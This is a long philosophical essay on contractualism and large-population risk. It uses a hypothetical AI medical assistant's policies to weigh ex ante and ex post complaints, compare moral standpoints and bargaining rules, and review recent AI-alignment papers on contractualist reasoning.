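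Critics doubt that the value of choice explains even the original case, because the warnings made Curious worse off. They imagine that the city could instead remove the waste secretly. Fewer people would suffer lung damage, but none of them would have had a chance to avoid it. If the city warned the public, more people would be injured, but all of them would have heard the warnings and ignored them. Most people think the city should warn the public, but Curious seems able to reject that policy because she is safer if the work is secret.

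Kumar replies that everyone has symbolic reasons not to let officials who think the public can't handle important information hide it. He adds that a principle must be judged by what a representative person in Curious's position would have reason to want, and people in general want control over the risks they face. The generic requirement, which was somewhat difficult for the dissenters, here supports the policy of informing people.

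Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, discusses a version of the same case. In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, he agrees that people's opportunities have value but thinks Scanlon measures that value wrongly. Voorhoeve would consider what outcomes a person can reach and how likely her dispositions make her to choose the good ones. His view still gives priority to preventing harms that people can't avoid by choosing well, but it also explains why we should protect people from their own harmful choices. On his view, a patient who tends to panic had a less valuable choice under Policy B than a calm patient who read the same words, so she still has a stronger complaint about her death. *Harmful Choices* (2013) criticizes both Scanlon and Voorhoeve for basing the significance of a choice on its value to the person who has it.

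Policies A and B resemble the city's two options, since ten people die if the assistant presses patients and 20 die if it informs them. But Policy B is harder to justify than the city's corresponding option, because these patients died from taking a warning seriously, while the city's residents were harmed by ignoring one. A patient who dies because she acted sensibly on what the assistant told her has a stronger complaint than Curious.

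Defenders of Policy A can also appeal to the value of choice against the dissenters. They can say that a dissenter should bear the consequences of her choice, since nobody forces her to accept treatment. She can answer that pressure makes the choice less valuable, and that she has reason not to want to defend her faith every time she is ill. Scanlon's remark that expressive reasons can be negative allows for that answer. But her complaint is weaker the more freedom Policy A leaves her to refuse.

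### Putting the requirements into software

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) proposes a way to make these requirements precise enough for artificial agents, such as household robots, to apply. Each moral reason combines a fact, a value and a person. For example, one reason might be that revealing a secret would violate a particular person's privacy. A weight represents how strongly that person sees the fact as promoting or violating the value, and the system discards reasons whose weight is below a threshold.

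The remaining reasons become arguments for or against an action. Under the rules, an objection must be personal to whoever raises it, so nobody can object to a physical harm that only somebody else would suffer. Reasons must also be generic, so the researchers use broad values, such as privacy and well-being, that anyone in a similar position could appeal to. Each argument normally contains one person's reason. When two arguments conflict, the weightier one wins, however many others support the loser.

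The researchers work through a single invented case. An agent knows that one person has secretly smoked a cigarette and is now talking to someone else, perhaps the smoker's partner. The smoker's reason for privacy has a weight of 3, and the other person's reason for wanting to know, autonomy, has a weight of 2. Both meet the threshold of 2, so the agent follows the stronger reason and keeps the secret. The paper also briefly mentions a self-driving car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paintwork. Neither case involves more than a few people, and the researchers report no trial with real users.

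Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the result by changing their own weights. Somebody in a household might notice this, but among a billion users a single person who exaggerated could outweigh everyone else. They expect that designers would usually assign the weights or infer them from context. That would make exaggeration harder, but the strength of a religious objection would depend on how well the designers understood the religion. Personal weights are also hard to reconcile with Scanlon's generic reasons, since two people in the same position could assign very different weights to the same burden.

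The method would reproduce the dissenters' problem. Suppose the action is for an assistant to press patients to accept treatment. A patient who would die if pressed has a reason of strength 100 against the action, and a patient who would die if not pressed has a reason of strength 100 in favour. A dissenter has a reason of strength 30 against it. Under the proposed rules, the two reasons of 100 defeat each other, and the reason in favour also defeats the dissenter's. The rules therefore give no verdict, even if ten million dissenters each have a reason of 99.

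## Does it help to judge each person's prospects in advance?

The complaints of 100 that tie the three policies belong to patients who would die, but nobody can identify those patients when the developer chooses a policy for the assistant. At that point, each of the billion users has only a tiny chance of being one of them. *Ex ante contractualism* keeps the strongest-complaint rule but applies it at the time of the choice, so each person objects to her prospects instead of what eventually happens to her.

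Several contractualists have adopted this view, and it is the most developed reply to the scale objection. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, recommends it because contractualists who go by actual outcomes can hardly justify the risks that most public policies create. Rahul Kumar defends it for activities such as commercial aviation. Scanlon originally rejected it. Fried recounts that he thought the people who fared badly under a principle could reject it if some alternative would leave nobody so badly off, even if the principle was a good bet for someone with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. He changed his mind in 2013, and Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, notes that he credited an early version of Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Critics discuss Frick's version of the view most.

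### One child at a time

In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines. The first is certain to save every child but will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. The second gives each child an independent 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying because the vaccine fails. The third works perfectly for 999,000 children and fails for 1,000 whose names the doctors already know.

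If complaints are measured ex post, the strongest complaint against the second vaccine comes from a child who dies, since some almost certainly will. The strongest-complaint rule then selects the first vaccine, which leaves a million children on crutches for life. Frick selects the second. Rüger illustrates Frick's reasoning with a single child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0, then the first vaccine is worth 8 and the second 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would give her the second. The same is true of every other child, so the doctors can tell each of them that they did what was best for her when they had to choose. With the third vaccine, they can't say that to the 1,000 children for whom they know it will fail.

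On this view, a large population doesn't give anyone a new complaint. If Ann were the only patient and died after the second vaccine, she would have lost a gamble that was well worth taking. Frick thinks her complaint is no stronger even if a million other children took the same gamble and one of them was bound to lose.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, gives another reason for ignoring the size of the population. Suppose a pollutant will make each of forty million Californians lose a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical that gives each of them an independent one-in-forty-million chance of death. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance that anyone dies is about 1 per cent, so an ex post contractualist might let the county release the chemical. If every local authority were that small, each could do the same. But on this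 view the state could not release the chemical to the same people, because a death somewhere in California is likely.

The same problem arises with the medical assistant. If a million towns of 1,000 people each chose a policy, nearly all could expect no deaths and would choose Policy B. A single developer choosing for the same billion people would face a tie, although ex ante complaints are the same whoever makes the decision.

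### The assistant's policies judged in advance

Each person's ex ante complaint is her certain burden plus the burden of death multiplied by her chance of dying:

| Policy | Each dissenter | Each other user | Strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: press | 30.000001 | 0.000001 | 30.000001 |
| B: inform and respect | 0.000002 | 1.000002 | 1.000002 |
| C: decline | 2.00005 | 2.00005 | 2.00005 |

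Policy B wins, as it did in the town. A one in 50 million chance of death adds only 0.000002 to a user's burden under B, because the discount shrinks a harm that could fall on anyone. The dissenters' burden stays at 30, because everybody knows that the assistant will press them.

Policy B still has ten more expected deaths than Policy A. Under leximin and the cancelling argument, those deaths are enough to decide in favour of Policy A. An ex ante contractualist replies that no single user can object much to an additional one in 100 million chance of dying.

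The scale gives death too little weight for this kind of calculation. If a slightly longer consultation counts as 1 and death as 100, a user ought to accept a 1 per cent chance of dying to avoid the longer consultation, which nobody would. If death counts as a million instead, the longer consultation is as bad as a one in a million chance of death, and the strongest complaints are 30.01 under A, 1.02 under B and 2.5 under C. The comparison still favours policy B, and would do so until B caused 1,500 expected deaths, three times as many as C causes.

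### The farmer under the flight path

Ann might lose her gamble, but she also stands to gain from it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses a case of Kumar's in which the person at risk gains nothing. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a busy flight path. He and ten million people like him each have a one in a million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris. One day a piece of an aircraft hits Jeb and he loses his left arm.

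Ex ante contractualism doesn't require every activity to benefit everyone, so it can permit air travel even though air travel can't be justified to Jeb as being in his interest. It compares his complaint with a traveller's. If losing an arm counts as a burden of 50, Jeb's risk of losing one counts as 0.00005. A traveller who had to give up flying would lose far more than that, so Jeb can't block air travel.

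A religious dissenter who refused to use the assistant also couldn't stop other people from using it if doctors' reliance on it exposed her to only a tiny risk. But she could reject a policy that was certain to put pressure on her whenever she fell ill. So ex ante contractualism protects a minority against predictable burdens but gives very little protection against remote dangers, even to people who get nothing in return.

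Kumar would permit air travel only if airlines take due care and anyone they injure can claim compensation. Endörfer doubts that ex ante contractualists can justify the second condition. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's injury. Promising that sum to each victim is worth 50 cents in advance to each person at risk, so a risk-neutral person would prefer a dollar in cash to the promise. If the airlines offered everyone a dollar instead, it would follow that nobody owes Jeb anything more after he loses his arm, which Endörfer calls callous.

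Ex ante contractualists can reply that everyone has a duty to help an injured person. Endörfer answers that if this duty is as generous as full compensation, it would make air travel acceptable to ex post contractualists too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage. If the duty covers only emergency care, the callousness remains. This objection is serious where money can repair the harm, but it helps ex post contractualists less with the medical assistant, because no payment can compensate a patient for her own death.

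In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) proposes a stricter standard, on the grounds that people must be able to consent to a risk in advance. Regulators should permit a socially beneficial but risky activity only if no one can be expected to be worse off because of it. They can meet this standard by imposing strict safety rules that protect those who would otherwise lose, or by redirecting some of the activity's benefits to them. Jeb could then object to air travel until he received a share of its benefits. On Endörfer's figures, though, anything over 50 cents would be enough, so despite having a great deal of power before the accident, Jeb may be left with very little after it.

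If Policy C stands for life without the assistant, Policy B meets this standard, since everyone's expected burden is lower under B than under C. Policy A fails because it raises each dissenter's expected burden from about 2 to about 30.

### Does the view just add up burdens?

Fried argues that judging prospects in advance leads back to adding up burdens across people. This is easiest to see when everyone faces the same risks. Each person's expected burden is then the total expected burden divided by the number of people, so the policy that gives each person the best prospects also has the lowest total. James concedes that, without a further argument, it is unclear how the ex ante view differs from cost-benefit analysis. He thinks contractualists can accept some adding up in public life while rejecting the kind that makes utilitarianism objectionable.

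Fried is right that, within a group of people who face equal risks, an ex ante contractualist weighs accidental deaths caused by the assistant much as a utilitarian would. But the dissenters and the other users don't have equal prospects, so adding up everyone's gains and losses still favours Policy A, while ex ante contractualism favours Policy B.

Fried allows for such cases. She even thinks a veto for people who face disproportionately large expected harms would be a desirable alternative to ordinary aggregation. But she objects that such cases are exceptions, at least for bodily harm, because we typically don't know how one person's risk differs from another's or can't act on the difference systematically. She also suspects that contractualists would abandon the veto when it became too expensive. A later paper, *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, similarly limits the ex ante view to a few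 stylized cases that rarely occur in practice.

That limitation matters less for a religious minority. Its members know what they object to, and a developer can predict that a policy of pressing patients will burden them. The collapse Fried describes is a greater threat to people whose only complaint is that they bear a small share of a common risk.

### An ambulance that won't brake

Frances Kamm uses her Ambulance cases to test whether it is enough to justify a policy before anybody is in danger. In the first, a town considers letting its ambulance speed, which will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm thinks the town may allow this. In the second, the ambulance must drive on even when braking would save a pedestrian, because five patients would die if it braked. That rule would also improve each resident's chance of survival, but Kamm rejects it. Even if the risk was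 once in the pedestrian's interest, driving on no longer is when braking would save them.

Frick answers with what he calls a *decomposition test*. A plan made up of several voluntary acts passes only if each act can be justified to everyone at the time somebody performs it. The test also rules out a lottery that selects a few unwilling people for painful medical experiments, even though everyone's prospects before the draw might be better because of the treatments that would result.

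Steuwer thinks the test explains a wartime story that may not be authentic. Pilots at an Allied air base had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Their commanders could have raised it to one in two by drawing lots, sending half the pilots out with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and keeping the rest at home. They refused. The lottery would have improved every pilot's prospects, but nobody could have justified to the losers the order to take off.

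Fried finds the change of perspective arbitrary. The pedestrian who wants the ambulance to brake is the same person who would have accepted the policy earlier, and contractualists need a reason to favor her later objection over her earlier acceptance. Fried suspects that they do so mainly out of horror at killing someone in plain sight.

Under the decomposition test, the policy has to let the assistant warn a patient urgently when her messages show that she is in danger. Suppose a patient under Policy B writes that she will wait a week, and her symptoms give her a one in two chance of dying if she does. Her complaint against a mild reply is now 50, although it was 0.000002 when the developer chose the policy. The developer can't answer her by pointing out that B gave her good prospects at that time. If she refuses treatment on religious grounds, the danger and the conviction are both hers,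 so nobody else's complaint outweighs her own.

### Certain costs and scattered risks

Sophia Reibetanz's Unexploded Mine case, which Suikkanen (2019) quotes in full in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, is more damaging. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains a mine, and one of them is certain to step on it. You alone can remove it, but going out in the bad weather will give you pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as pneumonia, but each labourer has only a 1 per cent chance of suffering it. His complaint is therefore a tenth as strong as yours, and ex ante contractualism permits you to leave the mine where it is.

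James suggests treating this as an easy rescue. In his version, each labourer faces a substantial chance of death and you face only a mild illness, so you shouldn't discount the labourers' claims to your help by the exact odds. That may work for a hundred labourers, but not for a billion users. Suppose an engineer could fix a fault by giving up a weekend, a burden of 1. If the fault will kill one of the billion users, each user's complaint is only 0.0000001. On the original scale, she could leave the fault alone unless it would kill more than ten million people. Even if death counted as a million, she could ignore a fault that would kill 999.

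Under the ex ante measure, each additional user weakens the complaint against a fixed number of deaths. Frick recognizes the difficulty. In his Miners case, which Suikkanen retells, a miner called Gareth is trapped underground. The money needed to rescue him could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3 to 1 per cent, saving two lives on average. Ex ante contractualism implies that Gareth should be rescued, because no other miner would forgo more than a two-percentage-point reduction in risk. Frick accepts this. But the answer remains the same with a million other miners, when preventing accidents would save 20,000 lives. Frick concludes that contractualism alone can't settle such a case and that the effect on general well-being must count as well.

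Rüger finds this unacceptably ad hoc, and points out that ex post contractualists could also appeal to general well-being whenever their theory gave the wrong answer. In the vaccine case, for example, they could choose the second vaccine because a million paralysed legs would be a greater overall loss than 1,000 deaths.

### Behind opaque glass

Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante view lets trivial harms to many people outweigh a death, which contractualism was meant to prevent. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages into separate glass boxes. You can let him shoot either at one box made of ordinary glass, which will kill the hostage inside, or at the other 25, which have thicker glass. The thicker glass will stop the bullets, but those 25 hostages will be slightly disfigured. On a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0, they will be at 9.5. If you can see that Zeta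 is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will tell you to save her.

Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is in which box. Each hostage has a one in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Shooting at that box gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, compared with 9.52 for shooting at the other 25. An ex ante contractualist must therefore let the villain kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make that permissible.

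The answer also depends on the number of hostages. The ex ante view would spare the person in the ordinary box if there were 20 but sacrifice her if there were 22, although her loss would be the same and nobody else would be hurt any worse. Frick describes his view as counting the numbers without aggregating. Each hostage, thinking only of herself, has a reason to prefer the shot at the single box. This does differ from utilitarianism, but Rüger replies that the victim is already in the box and gets nothing from the gamble.

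### Doomed and unlucky victims

Michael Otsuka devised a sequence of cases to test whether it matters that a victim already exists but nobody can identify her. Steuwer retells them. In each, the authorities can avert a catastrophe either by causing Bob Johnson in Florida to lose a leg or by exposing forty million Californians to danger:

- **Dust** will certainly kill one Californian, who has a genetic predisposition that nobody can detect in time.
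- **Wheel** will kill one Californian selected by a genuinely random roulette wheel in the sky.
- **Guns** points a separate gun at each Californian, and each gun has an independent one in forty million chance of firing.

Each Californian's apparent risk is one in forty million in all three cases. Otsuka would sacrifice Bob's leg in both Dust and Wheel, but Steuwer distinguishes them. In Dust, one Californian is already doomed, and it makes no moral difference that the authorities don't know her name. She can object to certain death, so her complaint outweighs Bob's. In Wheel, nobody has more than a tiny risk before the wheel turns, so the authorities may spin it. Steuwer's *objective ex ante* view discounts a harm only when its victim is still undetermined, not when the decision-maker can't find her, so it also protects the hostage behind the opaque glass.

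Steuwer adds a fourth case, Gas, to challenge ex post contractualists. A gas has a one in forty million chance of killing every Californian and will otherwise harm nobody. The expected number of deaths is one, as in Wheel and Guns. But no Californian, not even the worst-off, has more than a one in forty million chance of dying. To give the same answer in all these cases, ex post contractualists have to add up tiny complaints in Gas, which is hard to reconcile with their refusal to add up the disappointments of football viewers.

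Rüger, discussing Frick's view, doubts that a moral theory should depend on physical chances, which may not exist. Steuwer answers that chance depends on the level of description. Even if physics determines how every coin will land, nothing we can describe at the level of people and coins determines it before the toss. He therefore regards road accidents as matters of chance, but a lethal reaction caused by someone's genes as settled in advance.

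This distinction could bring back the scale objection. Suppose one user has an undetected allergy that makes the treatment fatal, and under Policy A the assistant is certain to persuade her to take it. Her complaint against A is 100. If all the deaths under Policy B depend on chance, the rule forbids A and the dissenters are safe. But if another user's illness and temperament already make it certain that she will wait too long and die under B, her complaint against B is also 100. Among a billion users, each policy could easily have one user who is certain to die under it, and the strongest complaints against the two policies would again be tied.

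### Counting the risk as well as the harm

Suikkanen combines the two measures. On his *risk-acknowledging* view, people object from the ex post position, where their harms aren't discounted by probability, but they can also object to the risks they had to live with. If somebody plays Russian roulette with you, you can complain about the risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and about both the risk and the shot if it does. The individualist restriction allows this because both complaints belong to the same person.

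In the vaccine case, a child who receives the first vaccine can object to her paralysed leg and to having faced a 100 per cent risk of paralysis. A child who dies after the second can object to her death and to having faced a 0.1 per cent risk of dying. If risks carry enough weight, the first child has the stronger combined complaint, so the doctors should choose the second vaccine.

Suppose a person's complaint equals the harm she actually suffers plus her expected burden multiplied by w, the weight given to risk. A dissenter's complaint against Policy A is then 30 + 30w. If a death counts as 100 whatever else has happened, someone from the majority who dies under Policy B has a complaint of about 100 + w. The dissenter's complaint is stronger only if w is greater than about 2.4, which means counting risk nearly two and a half times as much as the burden itself. With a smaller positive weight,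 the combined view usually chooses Policy A, because a member of the majority who dies under A had almost no expected burden beforehand.

Suikkanen's view can match any plausible set of verdicts if the weight it gives to risk is adjusted, and he considers this an advantage. But unless contractualists can set that weight independently of the verdicts, they have to decide whether the dissenters should win before choosing a weight that produces that result.

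### When the provider knows who is at risk

So far every user has had the same chance of dying. Suppose the provider now learns that all 20 expected deaths under Policy B will be among 1,000 users it can identify, none of them dissenters. Each of these users has a 2 per cent chance of death, which adds 2 to the 1 already counted for the slight nuisance. Under A and C, the risk of death is still spread equally over all users.

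| People who bear B's 20 expected deaths | Strongest complaint against B | Rule chooses | Rule chooses if C is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.000002 | B | B |
| 2,000 | 2 | B | B |
| 1,000 | 3 | C | B |
| 69 | 29.99 | C | B |
| 68 | 30.41 | C | A |

With 1,000 people at risk, the strongest complaint against Policy B is 3, and the rule switches to Policy C, even though nobody has become less safe under B and C has 500 expected deaths to B's 20. If C is unavailable, the dissenters lose only when 68 people or fewer bear all the deaths. That apparently generous margin depends on the lenient scale. If a death counts as a million, the rule switches to C when fewer than about 13.3 million known people bear B's deaths. If C is unavailable, the threshold for switching to A is about 689,000 people.

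The result also depends on which harms the provider investigates. If it discovered that C's 500 deaths would all occur within an identifiable group of fewer than 50,000 people, the strongest complaint against C on the original scale would exceed 3, and the rule would choose B again. Harm from a bad answer may leave a record in the provider's logs, but someone who gets no answer may die without the provider hearing of it. A provider that studies only the harm from bad answers will therefore be biased towards withholding answers.

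Frick allows decision-makers to leave victims unidentified when a test would be very expensive, because there are justifiable limits on how much anyone must spend to learn about a particular person. This justification does not apply when predicting who the victims will be costs little. James observes that a risk too small for one driver to consider can matter to a regulator who knows the larger pattern, and an AI provider with records of millions of conversations is more like the regulator.

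Rüger considers a version of the vaccine case in which doctors have identified the 1,000 children whom a vaccine won't help, but a computer failure destroys the results. On Frick's view, they may then use that vaccine, although they weren't permitted to while they had the names. Likewise, if the provider permanently deleted its list of the 1,000 users, it could return to Policy B. That would save 480 more lives in expectation than C, but it wouldn't make any of the 1,000 users safer.

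On Steuwer's view, if the 2 per cent risk is a fact about those users' situation, deleting the list would not remove their complaint of 3, and the rule would still choose C.

Under Morgan-Knapp's standard, the provider would have a better use for the list. If Policy C again stands for life without the assistant, the 1,000 users expect to be worse off under B, so a regulator would require the provider to protect them or give them some other benefit. Reducing their risk of death from 2 to 1 per cent would be just enough, because it would lower the strongest complaint against B to 2. It would also halve the expected deaths under B to ten, the same as under A.

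## Does it help to group people into types, or to divide the policy?

A provider that keeps a list of 1,000 users at special risk has already started grouping people. If it grouped everyone, it could compare the complaints of a few dozen groups instead of a billion individuals. It could also give each group its own policy, so the dissenters and their neighbours would no longer have to share one.

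### One standpoint or a billion

Contractualists already rely on standpoints to some extent. Scanlon's generic reasons are reasons that anyone in a certain position has, so he doesn't have to consult each person separately. Rawls judged a society's basic institutions from the positions of a few representative persons, chiefly the equal citizen and people at different levels of income and wealth. He pointed out that farmers divide into dairy farmers, wheat farmers and so on indefinitely, and that no manageable theory could consider every such group.

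The result depends on how finely we divide people. Suppose the complaint from each standpoint is the average burden of the people who occupy it. For the medical assistant's billion users, the strongest complaints are then:

| Standpoints on the list | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Patient" | 0.3 | 0.99 | 2 | A |
| "Dissenter" and "other patient" | 30 | 1 | 2 | B |
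| Every user separately | 100 | 100 | 100 | Any of them |

If "patient" is the only standpoint, the dissenters' burdens are averaged with everyone else's, and comparing complaints gives the same answer as adding up burdens. If every user has her own standpoint, the tie returns because some patients die. The two-entry list protects the dissenters only because whoever wrote it already thought religious refusal was a difference that mattered.

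Adding more standpoints doesn't help unless dissenters make up a large enough share of at least one of them. If dissenters make up a share d of the people in a standpoint, its average burden is 30d under Policy A and 1 − d under Policy B. If the standpoints were 200 countries with 1 per cent dissenters in each, the rule would therefore still choose A. It is certain to choose B only if dissenters make up more than one in 30 people in some standpoint, because 30d is then greater than 1, the highest average burden possible under B.

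At the other extreme, dividing people into very detailed types quickly brings back the original number of complaints. Thirty yes-or-no questions about belief, illness and circumstances distinguish just over a billion kinds of patient. A much shorter list may be enough to separate out the few people whose allergies make the treatment fatal, and their complaint against A is 100.

A short list might still protect the dissenters if it recorded reasons instead of averages. Every patient has reason to want the freedom to follow her conscience when she is ill, even if her conscience currently agrees with her doctor. Rawls's equal citizen has a similar interest in liberty of conscience. But we still have to decide how strong this reason is. If a patient values the freedom according to her 1 per cent chance of needing it, her complaint against Policy A is 0.3 again. If we count it at the full 30,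 its value to someone who needs it, we are again judging the policy from the dissenters' own standpoint.

### Who draws up the list

One sensible criterion separates people whenever some available policy would burden them very differently. This gives the dissenters a standpoint, but it also helps their opponents. Some of the other 990 million users may have an illness that makes concentrating painful, and for them Policy B's longer consultations are much worse than a nuisance. If their complaint is 40, it outweighs the dissenters' 30.

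To stop dividing, the developer has to say which differences are important enough to count. But comparing complaints was supposed to tell us how important each person's burden is, so the developer can't use the result to choose those differences. Rawls could stop early because he was concerned with basic rights and the distribution of income. He allowed race or sex to define a further position where a society based unequal rights on it. That wouldn't give the dissenters their own position, because Policy A treats everyone alike.

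The people affected could help write the list. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers who collect judgments about harm might choose raters from the people the harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it. Where raters disagree sharply, a developer might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

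A panel of affected people would work well for the dissenters, who know who they are and can explain what pressure does to them. It can't work in the same way for the patients who will die under Policy B, because nobody can recruit them in advance. The panel will therefore tend to include people with predictable burdens and leave out future victims of accidents. That suits contractualists who measure complaints ex ante, but not those who measure them ex post.

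### Approximating an agreement

Even with a good list, somebody has to work out what the people on it would accept. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by the psychologist Sydney Levine and 11 colleagues, proposes that AI systems do this by whatever method is worth the effort it takes. The paper first appeared in 2025, and a conference version followed in July 2026.

Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. A citizens' assembly comes fairly close, but it is slow and expensive. An AI system could instead simulate the negotiation, making reasonable guesses about what it doesn't know about the parties, or reuse the result of an earlier one. It could also settle many cases at once by fixing how much weight each person's welfare gets, or by adopting a simple rule. Applying a stored rule takes the least computation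 but is the least accurate.

To choose among these methods, the system would maximise the expected benefit of the agreement minus the cost of finding it. Levine and colleagues suggest measuring the benefit by the *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N

Here Δu₁ is what the first person gains compared with having no agreement, and so on for all N people.

Suppose that in the town of 1,000, Policy C is what happens without an agreement. Under Policy B, each dissenter then gains 2 and each other resident gains 1. A requirement that any agreement benefit everyone, like the uplift condition of Song and colleagues, rules out Policy A and so protects the dissenters from the worst policy.

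Dissenters are less safe above that minimum. Suppose a milder form of pressure put a burden of 1.9 on each dissenter and 0.9 on everyone else. Compared with Policy B, the ten dissenters' gains fall from 2 to 0.1, which divides the Nash product by about 10 trillion. The other 990 residents' gains rise from 1 to 1.1, which multiplies it by about 10^41. The product is therefore larger under the milder pressure, even though each dissenter loses 1.9 so that each of the others can gain 0.1. The strongest-complaint rule would keep Policy B. Choosing the largest product is the same as choosing the largest sum of logarithms, so the Nash rule is another way of adding up benefits across people.

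The product also becomes extremely large or small in large populations. If each of a billion people gains 1.1, the product has about 41 million digits. If each gains 0.9, it is a decimal that begins with about 46 million zeros. Whether the computation needed to produce an answer matters at all would then depend on the unit the developer used to measure everyone's gains. Comparing logarithms would avoid this problem, but it would still aggregate people's gains.

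A minority's protection also depends on what happens if nobody agrees. If the developer would then impose Policy A, each of the 990 residents would lose 1 by moving to B, so they have no self-interested reason to accept it. In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar criticize an earlier psychological article by Levine and others for confusing contractualism with contractarianism, which derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue that when the parties are unequal, strategic self-interest can't explain people's moral judgments without standards of fairness.

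Gabriel and Franklin, who also co-wrote the paper on AI, comment on the same psychological article in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*. They suggest modifying the theory to centre on impartial deliberation, and think this version could identify principles for AI and guide efficient moral reasoning by AI systems. Impartiality would stop the dissenters' weak bargaining position from counting against them, but it wouldn't settle whether to add up burdens. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, someone who wants to minimise their expected burden still chooses Policy A.

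### What the experiments tested

Levine and colleagues tested whether language models could vary their effort in this way. They wrote 130 short stories while developing their prompts, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to help write 240 more about dilemmas an AI agent might face. In the 120 hard stories, breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone involved. In the 120 easy ones, it would do serious harm and bring a small benefit only to the rule-breaker.

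In one hard story from the development set, a stranger offers a man named Hank $1 million to replace a single flower in his absent neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. The researchers count "yes" as correct because the neighbour would consent to such trivial damage if he benefited too. In an easy story, the stranger offers ten cents to have concrete poured down the neighbour's drains.

The team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini with four kinds of prompt. They asked for just a yes or no, told the model to apply obvious rules, told it to simulate a negotiation, or told it to decide first whether a rule or a negotiation was worth using. All the models were almost perfect on the easy stories. On the hard ones, following rules used few tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) but often gave the wrong answer. Simulated negotiation was nearly always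 right and used the most tokens. Letting the model choose fell between the two, and seemed to help o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

These results show that a prompt can get a model to spend more effort where a rule fails. They are weaker evidence that the answers were morally right. The researchers set the correct answers according to what would benefit everyone, and the negotiation prompt told the models to look for that and to ignore other ideas about rights. A model that followed the prompt would therefore score well even if mutual benefit were the wrong standard.

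The experiment also didn't include the conflict that matters to a dissenting minority. By design, breaking the rule benefits everyone in the hard stories and only the rule-breaker in the easy ones. The examples printed in the paper involve only a few people. In one, an assistant considers opening an absent colleague's private email archive to rescue a project. When simulating a negotiation, DeepSeek R1 concluded that the colleague, Chloe, would agree because she would share the bonus and keep her job. That is a safe guess because the story says she wants the project to succeed, but it would be a poor guess about someone who cared more about her privacy than her bonus. Levine and colleagues call for tests with a wider range of moral trade-offs.

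Two of the instructions would cause particular trouble in a system with many users. The negotiation prompt instructed the model to assume that its answer needn't set a precedent, since the parties could renegotiate every new case. But an assistant's answer to a common message is in effect a policy for everyone who sends it. The prompt for choosing a method recommended rules whenever a case was standard or the stakes were low. A consultation that is routine for most patients may not be routine for a dissenter, and the assistant will apply a rule that suits other people unless it detects the difference.

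### Is contractualism only for small groups?

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) describe contractualism as viable in "small-scale, high-stakes settings". If they are right, the scale objection might show only that people have applied the theory to settings it doesn't suit.

They model a moral reasoner with limited computing power. Its *breadth* is the number of people and relationships it distinguishes, and its *depth* is the number of steps ahead it looks. More breadth leaves less capacity for depth. On their account, a utilitarian considers many people at moderate depth, while a contractualist considers few people at great depth and judges by how the worst-off of them fares.

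The conclusion about small groups comes from this description, not from any test. Kanwal and colleagues define contractualist strategies as having low breadth, and call their sketches of the different ethical theories caricatures. Their formula also doesn't show that contractualism requires an especially large amount of computation. The amount depends on breadth and depth, whether the reasoner adds up the results or picks out the worst. Finding the strongest of a billion complaints takes as many steps as adding them up. Finding out what a billion people's complaints are would be much harder, but a utilitarian needs that information too.

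Kanwal and colleagues also measure every strategy's errors against a sum of welfare over people and relationships. By that standard, a contractualist is mistaken whenever the strongest complaint and the sum favour different policies. Contractualists reject the standard, so they needn't accept these errors as evidence against their theory.

The paper's worked example is more useful because it shows how grouping people can lead to worse results. An online platform has two extremists, two moderates and a connector through whom extreme views reach the moderates. In the long run, the best policy is to penalise only the extremists, since penalising the connector creates resentment that spreads to everyone. A planner that groups the connector with the extremists has to treat all three alike, so it can't choose that policy, and its result falls from about −0.63 to −0.96 on the paper's welfare scale.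 Looking further ahead doesn't improve this result. A planner that groups the two extremists together but keeps the connector separate loses nothing.

In the medical assistant case, treating "patient" as a single group likewise hides the dissenters' complaint. It also rules out giving them a policy of their own.

### Different policies for different people

Suppose the assistant begins by asking whether a patient wants it to argue with her if she refuses treatment. It gives dissenters Policy B and everyone else Policy A. Answering the question is a burden of 0.1. This is Policy E:

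| Policy | Each dissenter | Each other user | Total burden | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: press | 30 | 0 | 300 million | 10 |
| B: inform and respect | 0 | 1 | 990 million | 20 |
| E: ask, then give each group its own policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 million | 10.1 |

Policy E has the lowest total burden and lowers the strongest predictable complaint to 0.1, so someone who adds up burdens and someone who compares people's prospects can agree on it. The original conflict arose largely from treating everyone alike.

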